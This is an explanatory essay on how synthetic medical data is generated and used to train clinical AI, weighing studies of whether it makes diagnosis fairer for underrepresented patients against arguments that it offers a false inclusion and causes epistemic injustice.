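# Synthetic Data in Clinical AI: Epistemic Injustice and the Unequal Distribution of Harm

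## What synthetic medical data is, and the ethical ideas at issue

Synthetic medical data consists of artificial patient records, scans, notes or conversations that a model or simulation produces to stand in for data from real patients. Developers use it to build clinical AI, software that helps diagnose disease, read images or take a patient's history. It has no single agreed definition. *Synthetic Health Data* (Susser, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for datasets that are informative about the world but contain little or no actual measurement of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary, quoted in *Synthetic data in medicine*, uses it for new values created artificially through statistical modelling or computer simulation. The ethical dispute is about patients whom such data represents badly.

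A hypothetical patient is 58, has diabetes, cleans offices at night and speaks English as a second language. She is having a heart attack without chest pain, but she feels sick, her jaw aches and she is exhausted. The clinic's triage software rates her risk as low, and a hurried doctor sends her home with antacids.

The error could have started years earlier. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital holds 10,000 records of heart attacks, 300 of them without chest pain. The true share is higher, because the hospital mistook some heart attacks in women like her for reflux and never corrected the records. A generator, the model that produces synthetic data, learns from these source records and writes 100,000 artificial ones. It learns the usual case well but the unusual case badly, so only 1 per cent of its heart attacks lack chest pain, compared with 3 per cent in the source records.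 The triage software is the downstream model, the clinical system trained wholly or partly on the generator's output. It learns that heart attacks without chest pain are very rare and scores her accordingly, and if she survives, she may never learn that her heart attack was missed.

Smoothing is the loss of rare or atypical presentations as synthetic data shifts towards the common case, as in that drop from 3 per cent to 1. But some of these women were already missing from the hospital's data before any generator ran, and a developer who knew about the problem could have set the generator to produce more records like theirs.

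### How the generators work

The oldest methods spell the disease out. In a rule-based generator, experts write down the chance that a person of a given age develops diabetes, how often a diabetic sees a doctor, and so on, and the program rolls dice. A Bayesian network does this with a diagram, in which arrows run between variables and each variable has a table of probabilities given the ones that point to it. A small network for the hypothetical patient might be:

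P(age, diabetes, heart attack, chest pain) = P(age) × P(diabetes | age) × P(heart attack | age, diabetes) × P(chest pain | heart attack)

Here chest pain depends on the heart attack alone. If diabetes makes chest pain less likely during a heart attack, the model needs an arrow from diabetes to chest pain. Without it, synthetic patients with diabetes will have chest pain during a heart attack as often as those without. A cardiologist can, however, see that the arrow is missing and add it. Medical imaging uses a version of this approach. Innolitics' *FDA Grand Rounds on Synthetic Data* (2024), a transcript of a talk by the FDA researcher Elena Sizikova, describes a set of 45,000 artificial mammograms. The software builds a digital breast, inserts a mass and passes both through a simulated X-ray machine. The developer chooses the breast density and the size of the mass. Sizikova favors such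 methods because they offer control over bias, but they are slow and can produce unrealistic images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses no written rules and consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a fake record or image. The discriminator D takes real and fake examples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts D to raise the average of log D(x) over real examples x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over the fakes, and adjusts G to lower the same sum. In theory, training ends when the fakes have the same distribution as the real data. In practice, a generator can produce only a narrow range of convincing fakes, which researchers call mode collapse, and some kinds of patient are then missing from the output.

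Diffusion models, which now produce many synthetic images, learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real picture, such as a chest X-ray, and adds random noise in small steps until only static remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and subtracts the predicted noise step by step, and a label or a line of text can steer the result. Training minimises the average error over all the pictures, so an appearance that turns up once in a thousand images carries about a thousandth of the weight. FDA researchers used a diffusion model to make microscope images of tumour tissue, which a pathologist found very realistic. According to the Innolitics transcript, methods that learn directly from images can hallucinate anatomy, and they pass on the biases of the pictures they learned from.

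Large language models predict the next word from the words before it, so they can write a clinic note or a worried message from a patient on request. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys the techniques. Prompting a model with just a few examples is quick but tends to produce stereotyped phrasing. Some developers first draw a patient from an explicit list of ages, conditions and circumstances, then have the model put the case into words. Others have two copies of a model play doctor and patient, but the pair may drift towards easy cases, and a third copy added as a critic may share their blind spots. The main attraction of these techniques is that developers can ask for a specific case, such as a heart attack with jaw pain and no chest pain. It is harder to know whether the resulting patient talks like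 a real one, because most of the studies in the survey test their systems on more synthetic conversation.

### What developers use it for

Some developers replace real data with synthetic data altogether. A hospital that cannot release its records can publish a synthetic copy, and anyone who builds on it sees only what the generator kept. Privacy is the main selling point, though Susser and colleagues caution that synthetic data makes re-identifying people harder, not impossible. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* attributes the remaining risk partly to outlier records and rare combinations of traits. The records that most endanger privacy therefore belong to unusual patients, and a careful publisher has a reason to blur them even though this makes them less accurate.

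Synthetic data is perhaps more often used to supplement a real dataset. The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes a research programme on this and gives the reasons: real data can be costly or unsafe to collect, privacy rules restrict it, and some diseases are rare. In the hypothetical case, the 300 real records would stay in the dataset but make up a smaller share of it once the generated records were added.

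Balancing is a more targeted form of topping up. The developer generates extra patients from a group that the records under-represent, until the model has enough of them to train on. Susser and colleagues grant that this could work "in theory". The difficulty is that the generator has the least data to learn from for the groups the developer most needs it to simulate.

In simulated consultations, the generator produces the patient's side of the conversation as well as the symptoms. Developers can train a diagnostic chatbot on thousands of these consultations before any real patient uses it, but the chatbot then learns how patients talk from a model's imitation of them.

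For all these uses, developers judge synthetic data by its fidelity, meaning how closely it resembles the real data, or by its utility, meaning how well it works in place of the real data for a particular task. Either measure can look excellent on average while the data fails a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average.

### Which clinical systems have learned from it

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that takes a medical history and proposes diagnoses, is a well-documented case. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, fine-tuned it on 89,027 transcripts of real medical visits, together with exam questions, summaries of notes and, in every round of training, 11,686 simulated dialogues. AMIE itself played the patient, the doctor, a moderator who decided when the conversation was over, and a critic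 who knew the right diagnosis. The team gave two reasons for simulating. Real transcripts missed many conditions, and they were "noisy", full of interruptions, slang and implicit references. (Slang is also how some people describe their symptoms.)

The simulation widened AMIE's range. The real transcripts covered 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, while the simulated ones covered 5,230 conditions, and nearly four fifths of the simulated dialogues concerned the less common ones. But including more rare diseases does not necessarily mean including rare forms of common diseases. Each round contained only four dialogues for each common condition and two for each less common one, which leaves little room for variety within a disease. AMIE based its simulated patients on web passages about each condition. Another language model had first filtered these passages, keeping those it rated as good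 descriptions of the "common" demographics, symptoms or treatment. The filter was meant to remove irrelevant pages, but it might well have also removed a passage about heart attacks without chest pain.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in 159 text consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. In a further test with simulated patients only, AMIE was robust to many kinds of patient personality but less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

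A different version of AMIE was tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with it before urgent care appointments at a Boston practice between April and November 2025, while a physician watched every conversation. This version ran on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning, and the team used simulated patients only to adjust its prompts and the phases of the conversation. This does not settle what data Gemini itself was trained on. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, and no supervisor had to stop a chat. Participants needed English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's online portal and a device other than a phone, so the hypothetical cleaner would not have qualified.

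AMIE has not since become an ordinary clinical product. In August 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) still presented it as a research system, demonstrated in simulated settings. In October, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed evaluation in a primary care clinic.

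It is often impossible to tell whether a clinical AI product already on the market was trained on synthetic data. One FDA category of radiology software covers algorithms "trained with clinical and/or artificial data", according to the definition reproduced in RegDataLab's *510(k) K241329*, so a product's category does not show which kind was used. The FDA cleared Fujifilm's lung nodule detector on May 27, 2026, and the device description in the clearance document (FDA, 2026) gives the training material as "chest CT images". The document gives much more detail about testing, which involved fifteen radiologists and 300 scans from three US regions.

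Information about the patients is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found that study participants' demographics were not reported for 95.5 per cent of devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5 per cent of the public summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 included race or ethnicity.

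It is hard to find a cleared device whose maker openly reports synthetic training data, but disclosure is so poor that this is weak evidence that none exists. The study behind Daniels (2024), *Almost half of FDA-approved AI medical devices...*, found that 226 of 521 devices had no published clinical validation data. Validation concerns whether the finished product works on patients, not what it was trained on, so this count does not support the headline's claim that those devices were not trained on real patient data. For systems in ordinary use, the harm in the hypothetical case is therefore neither demonstrated nor ruled out.

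### Wronging someone as a knower

Some philosophers think that the harm, if real, would go beyond the missed heart attack. Miranda Fricker coined the term epistemic injustice for "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025, *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*).

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd extended the idea to illness, arguing that being ill is enough to attract this prejudice because clinicians may take sick people to be confused, overwrought or prone to exaggeration. In their opening example, a woman being stitched after childbirth tells the doctor that it really hurts and asks about anaesthetic. He calmly answers that there is no need because he has nearly finished.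 Nielsen and colleagues doubt that this example supports the argument. An injection would have meant at least two more pinpricks, so the doctor may have believed her and merely failed to explain himself. Whether the doctor believes the patient also matters in the hypothetical clinic, where a doctor who thinks that women like this patient dramatise commits testimonial injustice, but one who believes everything she says and then trusts the software's score may not.

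Hermeneutical injustice occurs at an earlier stage, when a person cannot make sense of her experience, or cannot communicate it, because people like her had no part in forming the shared concepts. Fricker's medical example is post-natal depression. Before women had the term and had discussed their experiences with each other, a new mother could mistake her misery for a personal failing, and so could her husband and doctor.

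Kristie Dotson uses the term contributory injustice for cases where the concepts exist but the people in charge will not use them. For example, a patient with chronic fatigue syndrome might report a "crash", the word patients use for a collapse a day or two after exertion, and a doctor who has heard the word many times might write down "tired". Kidd and Carel describe a similar problem, which they call wilful hermeneutical ignorance. They argue that most ill people can describe their experience perfectly well in their own terms, but that those terms play little or no role in clinical decisions.

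All three definitions seem to require a prejudiced or negligent person, or a prejudiced society, so applying them to software is contentious. Bueter and Jukola (2025) offer one way around this problem in *Multi-professional healthcare teams, medical dominance, and institutional epistemic injustice*. They argue that an institution's rules and hierarchies can deflate people's credibility in ways that do not reduce to any individual's attitude. Patients suffer when they cannot work out how they must speak to be believed.

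### The four principles

Medical ethics has an older vocabulary for the same case. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first edition 1979): respect for autonomy (letting patients make informed choices about their own care), beneficence (acting for their good), non-maleficence (avoiding causing them harm) and justice (distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly). Each principle is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case.

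Non-maleficence covers careless risk as well as deliberate injury. The people who built and bought the triage software therefore had a duty to take due care, for instance by checking how it handles heart attacks without chest pain, and good intentions do not excuse a failure to do so. Justice concerns who is harmed by the errors that remain. Software that catches more heart attacks overall is better in terms of beneficence, but it may still be unjust if the ones it misses are concentrated among patients who already get the worst care. Beauchamp and Childress give no formula for fairness; equal shares, need and priority to the worst off can all lead to different verdicts on the same software.

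There are four main views on cases like this one. Optimists hold that synthetic data can make medical AI fairer by adding the kinds of patients missing from real records. Critics call this false inclusion, because underserved people appear in the dataset without anyone having examined or consulted them. Others hold that these patients suffer epistemic injustice in addition to any misdiagnosis. Sceptics reply that accuracy matters most and that anyone who alleges epistemic injustice has to show it. The four groups disagree about whether generators lose uncommon presentations, and which patients this affects; whether the resulting models perform worse for those patients; who, if anyone, finds out; and what developers and clinics owe to the few when most patients benefit.

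## The view that synthetic data can make medical AI fairer

Optimists begin with the shortage of data on some patients. A model trained on a hospital's records learns most about the patients who appear in them most, and it tends to do worse on everyone else. In *Large language models and synthetic health data*, Smolyak, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues (2024) argue that racial minorities are scarce in clinical trials and health records, that models often underperform for them as a result, and that synthetic patients could help fill the gap. Most optimists would accept this argument. Data from real patients would be better, but it is slow to collect, and legal, political and technical barriers stop hospitals from pooling what they already have, so models continue to underperform for the same people in the meantime.

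The shortage can be severe. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) worked with 66,760 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, of which 45,102 showed White patients and 2,452 Asian patients. The hospital would need about eighteen times as many images of Asian patients to match the number for White patients. The team's generator produced more than half a million X-rays in 360 hours of processor time.

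Extra synthetic examples help only if the model learns something true from them about the underrepresented group. Researchers have tested whether it does on stored records and images, but none of the experiments followed patients in a clinic that used the resulting model.

### Adding Black patients to intensive care records

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, ran perhaps the most direct test on patient records. They used two cohorts from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients in Boston. The first has 3,343 people with acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), 395 of them Black and 2,948 White, with 20 variables recorded at 48 points over their first two days. The second has 4,192 people with sepsis, 461 Black and 3,731 White, with 44 variables recorded at 15 points, four hours apart.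 The team left out all other ethnic groups to test one minority at a time.

Their generator, CA-GAN, is a generative adversarial network that takes a label. A network that trained on the Black patients alone would have only 395 people from whom to learn what low blood pressure does to a body. CA-GAN trains on everyone and gives both of its networks each patient's ethnicity. Training pushes the generator to lower this sum:

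−(average of D(G(z, y), y)) + λ × Σ |r_syn(i, j) − r_real(i, j)|

Here z is the noise and y the label. The first term falls when the discriminator D gives synthetic records high scores. The second compares the correlation r between each pair of variables i and j in the synthetic and real records, and λ sets how much weight a mismatch gets. If urine output falls with blood pressure in real patients, it should also do so in synthetic ones. After training, the team fixes the label at "Black" and generates synthetic patients until the two groups are the same size. In the sepsis cohort, this means about seven synthetic Black patients for each real one.

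The team first compared how closely the output of CA-GAN and two other methods resembled real data. SMOTE, a simple and popular method, picks a real record and one of its nearest neighbours and places a new record somewhere between them. The other method was an earlier network of the same family as CA-GAN, without the label. On a standard measure of divergence, where zero means identical distributions, CA-GAN's median across the hypotension variables was 0.006, against 0.027 for the earlier network and 0.034 for SMOTE. On sepsis, CA-GAN and SMOTE tied at 0.023, while the earlier network came last at 0.061 and also showed signs of mode collapse. SMOTE's records lay so close to real ones that they raise a privacy concern. All three methods reproduced variables with a few extreme values poorly, and in the sepsis data the synthetic values tended to drift towards the median.

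The fairness test then used a separate model to predict whether a sepsis patient's last blood lactate reading would exceed a clinical threshold. This prediction matters because lactate guides treatment. The model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient whose reading exceeds the threshold above a random patient whose reading does not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Patients in the test set | AUC, real data only | AUC, with synthetic Black patients added |
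|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| White | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| Both | 0.611 | 0.629 |

The gap shrank from about 8 points to 2, a statistically significant change, mostly because predictions for Black patients improved. The small loss for White patients is within the margin of error. This result supports the optimists' view, though a model with an AUC of 0.62 still predicts lactate poorly for all patients.

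It is less clear that CA-GAN itself caused the improvement. Marchesi and colleagues compared it with SMOTE and the earlier network only on how closely the synthetic data resembled the real data, and included neither in the lactate test. They also didn't try simply counting each real Black patient several times. Leaving out SMOTE matters because, on the divergence measure, it reproduced the sepsis patients' lactate values far more closely than CA-GAN did (0.002 against 0.119), although CA-GAN did better on a second measure. The experiment supports balancing the data, but a simpler way of balancing it might have worked as well.

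The median error can also fall while the error on some measurements rises. When the team forecast the measurements of Black patients with hypotension, adding synthetic data cut the median error from 8.5 to 6.8, but the error on the Glasgow Coma Score, which rates how conscious a patient is, roughly tripled.

### Images made to order

The optimistic case in medical imaging draws heavily on *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023). The team, from DeepMind and Google, trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image. They used the models to generate new images with equal numbers from each group, keeping diseases as common as before, and then trained classifiers on a mix of real and synthetic images. They measured fairness as the gap in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups.

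For microscope slides of lymph nodes, the team compared hospitals rather than groups of patients. Synthetic images narrowed the gap between hospitals and, combined with altered colours, raised accuracy at an unseen hospital by 7.7 percentage points. On chest X-rays from a new source, average AUC rose by 5.2 per cent and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6 per cent. The largest gains came in dermatology, where the team had deliberately limited one sex to at most 100 training images. On photographs from Australia, sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the model correctly identifies) rose by 63.5 per cent for four high-risk conditions, and the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5.

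Some of that improvement came from additional real patients. The dermatology generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, while the classifiers' real, labelled images all came from Hawaii and California. This is a legitimate advantage, since many hospitals have images that no expert has had time to label. But because the generator was passing on information from real Australian patients, the result does not show that a generator trained only on a small dataset can fill that dataset's gaps.

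Ktena and colleagues also speculate that the synthetic images helped because they may be more "canonical" examples of each disease than real ones. Experts had confidently identified melanoma in only 5 of more than 15,000 training images, while the generator could produce unlimited clear examples. A classifier may well learn the basics faster from such examples, but they may help less with patients whose melanoma looks unusual. The team wrote that synthetic data should only ever complement further data collection.

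Their successors allow much finer control over the images. For RoentGen-v2, Moroianu and colleagues adapted a general image generator to X-rays, using prompts that give a patient's age, race and sex followed by the radiologist's written impression. They then rewrote each impression eight times, once for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and varied the age by up to five years. An impression of pneumonia in a White man could therefore also be used to generate an X-ray of a synthetic Asian woman with pneumonia. Software checked whether each image matched the requested age, race and sex, and the team discarded any prompt whose images kept failing.

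This produced 565,154 images. The team had divided its 623,712 prompts evenly among the four groups, so each should have had about 156,000 images. White, Black and Hispanic patients came very close to that number, but Asian patients, who had the fewest real images, got 97,903. More than a third of the prompts for Asian patients failed, compared with fewer than two in a thousand for any other group, and these failures made up about 99 per cent of everything the team discarded.

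Mixing synthetic and real images raised the classifiers' average AUC by 2.7 per cent across five hospital datasets, while training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards raised it by 6.5 per cent. On the Boston data, seven of the eight combinations of sex and race gained, and the exception was Asian women. The gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served combinations stayed at 0.149. On a second dataset, from outside the hospital that supplied the training images, all eight combinations gained and the gap fell from 0.051 to 0.038.

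The team also measured underdiagnosis, where the classifier reports no finding in someone who has one. The gap between groups fell by 19.3 per cent on average, which is probably the study's most encouraging result, because ill patients can be sent home when their condition is missed. But none of the training recipes used synthetic images with the original demographic mix, so the gains might have come from balancing the demographic groups or just from adding half a million images.

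*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained with and without synthetic data to identify COVID-19 in chest CT scans. The researchers generated 40,000 synthetic slices, or single cross-sections, with 2,000 for every combination of sex, age band and diagnosis. They trained one classifier on these and then on 585 real slices. It scored 0.52 in its worst-served group by sex and age, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices scored 0.17 in its worst-served group. When the synthetic slices instead matched the real mix of ages and sexes, the classifier did worse than the one trained only on real data, however many real slices followed. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from balancing the synthetic data across groups.

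The comparison with real data is weaker than it looks, because the generator had learned from 62,829 other real slices that the real-data classifier never saw. The test images appear to come from that same set, and if so, the synthetic slices contained information about the test patients. The comparison between balanced and unbalanced synthetic data is largely unaffected, because both came from the same generator. The team may also not have balanced the ages as intended. A separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only about a third of the synthetic images, when guessing among five bands would be right a fifth of the time. The study grouped patients only by sex and age, so it provides no evidence about race.

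*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes a similar design, in which a generator called ChexGen adds synthetic X-rays of underrepresented groups until they match the majority in number. The paper reports performance for the worst-served group separately from the gap between groups, which is good practice because the gap can also close when performance for the best-served group falls. It also reports results by age, by race, and by the two combined.

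### When extra patients do not help

Two studies from March 2026 found no benefit from adding synthetic records. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque et al., 2026) used the records of 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia. The researchers' generator produced artificial medical histories, each a sequence of visits with ages and diagnoses. They kept about 700,000 per run after removing faulty ones, such as the nearly 8 per cent that described patients without diabetes. A model trained only on these histories predicted chronic kidney disease in real patients with an AUC of 0.70, against 0.73 for one trained on real data.

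That strongly supports publishing synthetic copies of private records, since researchers elsewhere would lose little accuracy on this task, but it is not evidence about fairness. Adding the synthetic histories to the real ones brought no improvement, either overall or for men and women separately. The team's explanation is that with so many real patients, the model had nothing left to learn. The records include no social characteristics except age and sex, so nobody can check the result by ethnicity or income. The generator also made larger relative errors for conditions that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and it put too many women in most of its cohorts.

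The second study tested ethnic balancing directly, with a far smaller dataset. Callender, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCraft*, built an AI assistant that guides researchers through making synthetic data, and tried it on NHANES, a US national health survey. Their sample had about 2,900 people, 122 of whom reported a past heart attack. The team used four generators to add synthetic people until every ethnic group was the same size, then trained models to predict who had had a heart attack. With all four generators, performance fell overall and within the sex and ethnic groups.

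Callender and colleagues reasonably point out that the model already worked well (an AUC of 0.818) and about equally well for each group, so there was little unfairness to remove. The test also appears to have used the same survey respondents on whom the original model had trained, which would bias the comparison against the added synthetic data. The study is still a useful warning, because the generators gave conflicting results for the groups they were meant to fill out. In the real survey, Black participants had 1.6 times the odds of a past heart attack of Mexican Americans of the same age, sex and health measurements, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.1. When the generators produced complete synthetic versions of the survey, this odds ratio was 5.3 in one version and 0.56 in another. A researcher who saw only one version could conclude that Black Americans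 were at exceptional risk, or that they were relatively safe. The generator with the strictest privacy protection also reduced the Black share of the sample from 10 per cent to 3.

Later experiments found that synthetic data made results worse for some groups. Whether it helps or harms probably depends on where the generator gets its information.

### What a generator can borrow

Synthetic data can balance the number of records for each group without balancing the information about them. Suppose a hospital has records of 30 women with diabetes who had heart attacks, and 9 of them had jaw pain. The best estimate of the share with jaw pain is 30 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 15 or 45 per cent. A generator trained on these records then produces 3,000 more, about 900 of them with jaw pain. The same formula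 now gives a standard error of 0.8 points, a tenth of the original, although no more women have been examined. If jaw pain was unusually common or rare among the 30 women by chance, the synthetic records will reproduce that error.

Synthetic records can still be useful, because a larger group has more influence on training. A developer can get the same effect without a generator, by repeating the real records or giving errors on them more weight, so synthetic data should be judged by whether it works better than those methods. Smolyak and colleagues call for this kind of comparison with other fairness methods. Ktena and colleagues made one in dermatology, where repeating real images narrowed the gap slightly and synthetic images did considerably better on the Australian photographs.

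A generator can add knowledge from other patients. CA-GAN learned from thousands of White patients how blood pressure, urine output and lactate move together, and applied those patterns to Black patients. RoentGen-v2 learned what fluid around a lung looks like from patients in all groups. This is sound when the groups' bodies work alike, and it can be better than anything a model could learn from 30 records. But the generator also fills gaps with other patients' symptoms where the groups differ, and the more it does so, the harder this is to detect from the data alone.

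Marchesi and colleagues have the best evidence that borrowing works. They removed 80 per cent of the women's data from the sepsis cohort, trained CA-GAN on what was left, and tested how well models could forecast measurements in other women. The median error was 4.8 with the depleted data, 3.2 with synthetic data alone (about the same as with the full real dataset), and 2.9 with synthetic and real data combined. By this measure, which is crude because the median runs across variables with different units, the generator fully made up for the missing women. But the team describes no medical criterion for choosing whom to remove, so the remaining women were presumably much like those removed. Patients whom a hospital misdiagnoses or never sees are unlikely to resemble the ones in its records as closely.

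Draghi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data*, tried to target individual patients with a method called BayesBoost. It first runs a classifier and selects the people whose predictions are uncertain, with a probability of disease between 0.4 and 0.7. A Bayesian network then generates more records like theirs. This answers a common complaint that balancing by race or sex does not help an unusual patient in a large group. In a trial where the team had deliberately removed some patients from certain ethnic groups, BayesBoost identified those groups and restored their numbers. The trial used artificial records modelled on British general practice, so it shows that the method can find a gap its designers made. BayesBoost also cannot flag a patient for whom the classifier makes a confident but wrong prediction, because it selects only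 uncertain ones.

The hypothetical cleaner with jaw pain is likely to be such a patient. If a generator trained on her hospital's mistaken records is asked for more women like her, it will produce more records of women diagnosed with reflux. The dataset will then appear to represent such women well, which is the false inclusion that critics object to.

Smolyak and colleagues concede that a generator with few examples gets worse at producing rare cases, which are the most valuable ones, but they note that a large language model adds knowledge from outside the hospital. Its training data includes textbooks and case reports in which heart attacks present as nausea and jaw pain, so it can generate records of such patients even if the local records contain none. If medicine has already described a presentation, this could fill a gap that balancing the local data could not. But if doctors everywhere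 have misread a group's symptoms, the textbooks will have the same gap as the records.

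## The view that synthetic data gives underserved patients a false inclusion

Critics doubt that a dataset includes a group of people just because it contains records labelled as theirs. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, applies this doubt to medicine. In her example, people from deprived areas make up 0.5 per cent of a dataset but 15 per cent of the population it is supposed to describe, and a researcher uses a GAN to generate the missing records. If the dataset had 10,000 records, 50 would come from real people in deprived areas, and the researcher would need to add about 1,700 synthetic ones, or 34 for each real person. The GAN would have to infer these people's behaviour, social lives and illnesses as well as their incomes.

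Her argument is an ethical analysis, not an experiment, and it has four premises:

1. Deep-learning generators are opaque, so they can amplify a bias in their source data without anyone noticing.
2. A generator cannot realistically portray patterns that its source data lacks.
3. Synthetic data calls for informed consent at two stages, from the people whose records train the generator and from the patients whose care relies on the result. Opacity undermines both.
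4. A dataset that looks representative takes away the pressure to recruit real people.

Baggio concludes that synthetic data does not fix the gaps in medical data and may widen them. She would rather remove the barriers that keep people out of research.

### Bias that nobody notices

If a hospital has admitted Black patients to intensive care later than equally ill White patients, a generator trained on its records can't detect that this was unfair. Its synthetic Black patients are also admitted late, and a model trained on them may learn that Black patients need to be sicker before they qualify. The generator has then reproduced the bias, but it would amplify the bias only if the delay were longer in the synthetic records than in the real ones. Baggio thinks this could happen because learning algorithms strengthen some associations in their data, but she gives no measured case from a medical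 generator. Susser and colleagues, on whose essay she builds, come closer to giving one when they report that common tools such as HealthGAN can reproduce some sociodemographic groups more faithfully than others.

That finding also counts against Baggio's claim that opacity makes amplification undetectable. Researchers can compare synthetic records with real ones, group by group, without knowing how the network works. They need enough real records to do so, and Susser and colleagues point out that there may be too few for rare or understudied conditions. A comparison based on fifty people from deprived areas would not reveal much. The shortage of real records is therefore a bigger obstacle to detection than opacity, although opacity makes errors harder to repair. According to *Synthetic artificial intelligence in cardiology*, synthetic data often has no audit trail, so a developer who finds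 a faulty record may be unable to trace the cause.

Baggio considers the objection that if nobody can trace what a generator does to a bias, nobody can say that it made the bias worse, and it might even have reduced it. She accepts this, but replies that the uncertainty is itself an ethical problem, because the possible harms include misdiagnosis and exclusion from effective treatment. This is a good reason to test synthetic data before using it, as she recommends, but a weaker reason to avoid it altogether, because a model trained only on the real records also puts underserved patients at risk.

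Another objection is that researchers already accept imputation, which estimates a patient's missing values from similar patients, so they have no reason to object to synthetic data. Baggio replies that imputation has a track record. Her PubMed search in June 2025 found more than 1,500 publications on it, going back to 1989. Researchers also routinely run sensitivity analyses, repeating a study with different imputation methods to see whether the conclusion holds. She says synthetic data has no established validation framework and no meaningful sensitivity analyses.

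A short track record is a temporary problem. She is also too pessimistic about sensitivity analysis. Callender and colleagues' trial of four generators worked much like a sensitivity analysis, and it revealed very different odds of a past heart attack for Black participants. Her point about scale is stronger, because a generator invents the whole patient. Imputation estimates a missing value, such as blood pressure, for someone who took part in the study, and the rest of that person's record limits how wrong the estimate can be.

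### A thousand records from ten patients

Simple arithmetic supports part of the claim that a generator cannot represent what its source data lack. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, warn against generating 1,000 synthetic records from ten Native American patients, because doing so treats a diverse population as homogeneous. Their example is hypothetical, and they do not work through the arithmetic.

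Suppose one in ten people in the group has a certain presentation of a disease, and the ten patients are a random sample. The chance that none of them has this presentation is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35 per cent. In that case, a generator that copies patterns from these ten patients alone will leave it out of all 1,000 records, and generating another million would not add it. There is a 39 per cent chance that exactly one patient has it. The synthetic data will then get the frequency about right, but its hundred or so cases will all be variations on one person, with that person's age and other illnesses. In the remaining 26 per cent of samples, at least two patients have it, and the synthetic data will make it at least twice as common as it really is.

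The larger number of records also makes estimates look more precise than they are, as it did with the 3,000 records made from 30 women. If none of ten real patients has the presentation, the true share could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An analyst who mistook the 1,000 synthetic records for real ones would put that limit at 0.3 per cent. The hospital would need 29 real patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the presentation at least once, and probably more in practice, because the patients who reach a hospital are not a random sample of their community.

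A generator that also learns from other patients might do better, since the missing presentation may appear in their records. Baggio doubts that it would, based on evidence from weather forecasting, but she acknowledges that this limitation "has not been adequately studied in healthcare".

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. It badly underestimated them, forecasting Hurricane Lee of 2023 as a Category 3 storm. Another version, trained on equally little data but with the strong storms left in, did fairly well, so the smaller dataset did not explain the errors. All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so the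 standard scores did not reveal the failure. Standard scores could likewise miss a medical model's failure on unusual patients.

Baggio cites this study as showing that models cannot extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, but leaves out its more hopeful result. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins. A follow-up study appeared in October 2026, five months after Baggio's article. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh et al., 2026) examined forecasts of the April 2024 storm in Dubai, which brought nearly twice the heaviest rainfall in the models' training data for that area. Two of the three models forecast it accurately up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "translocation", or learning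 from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

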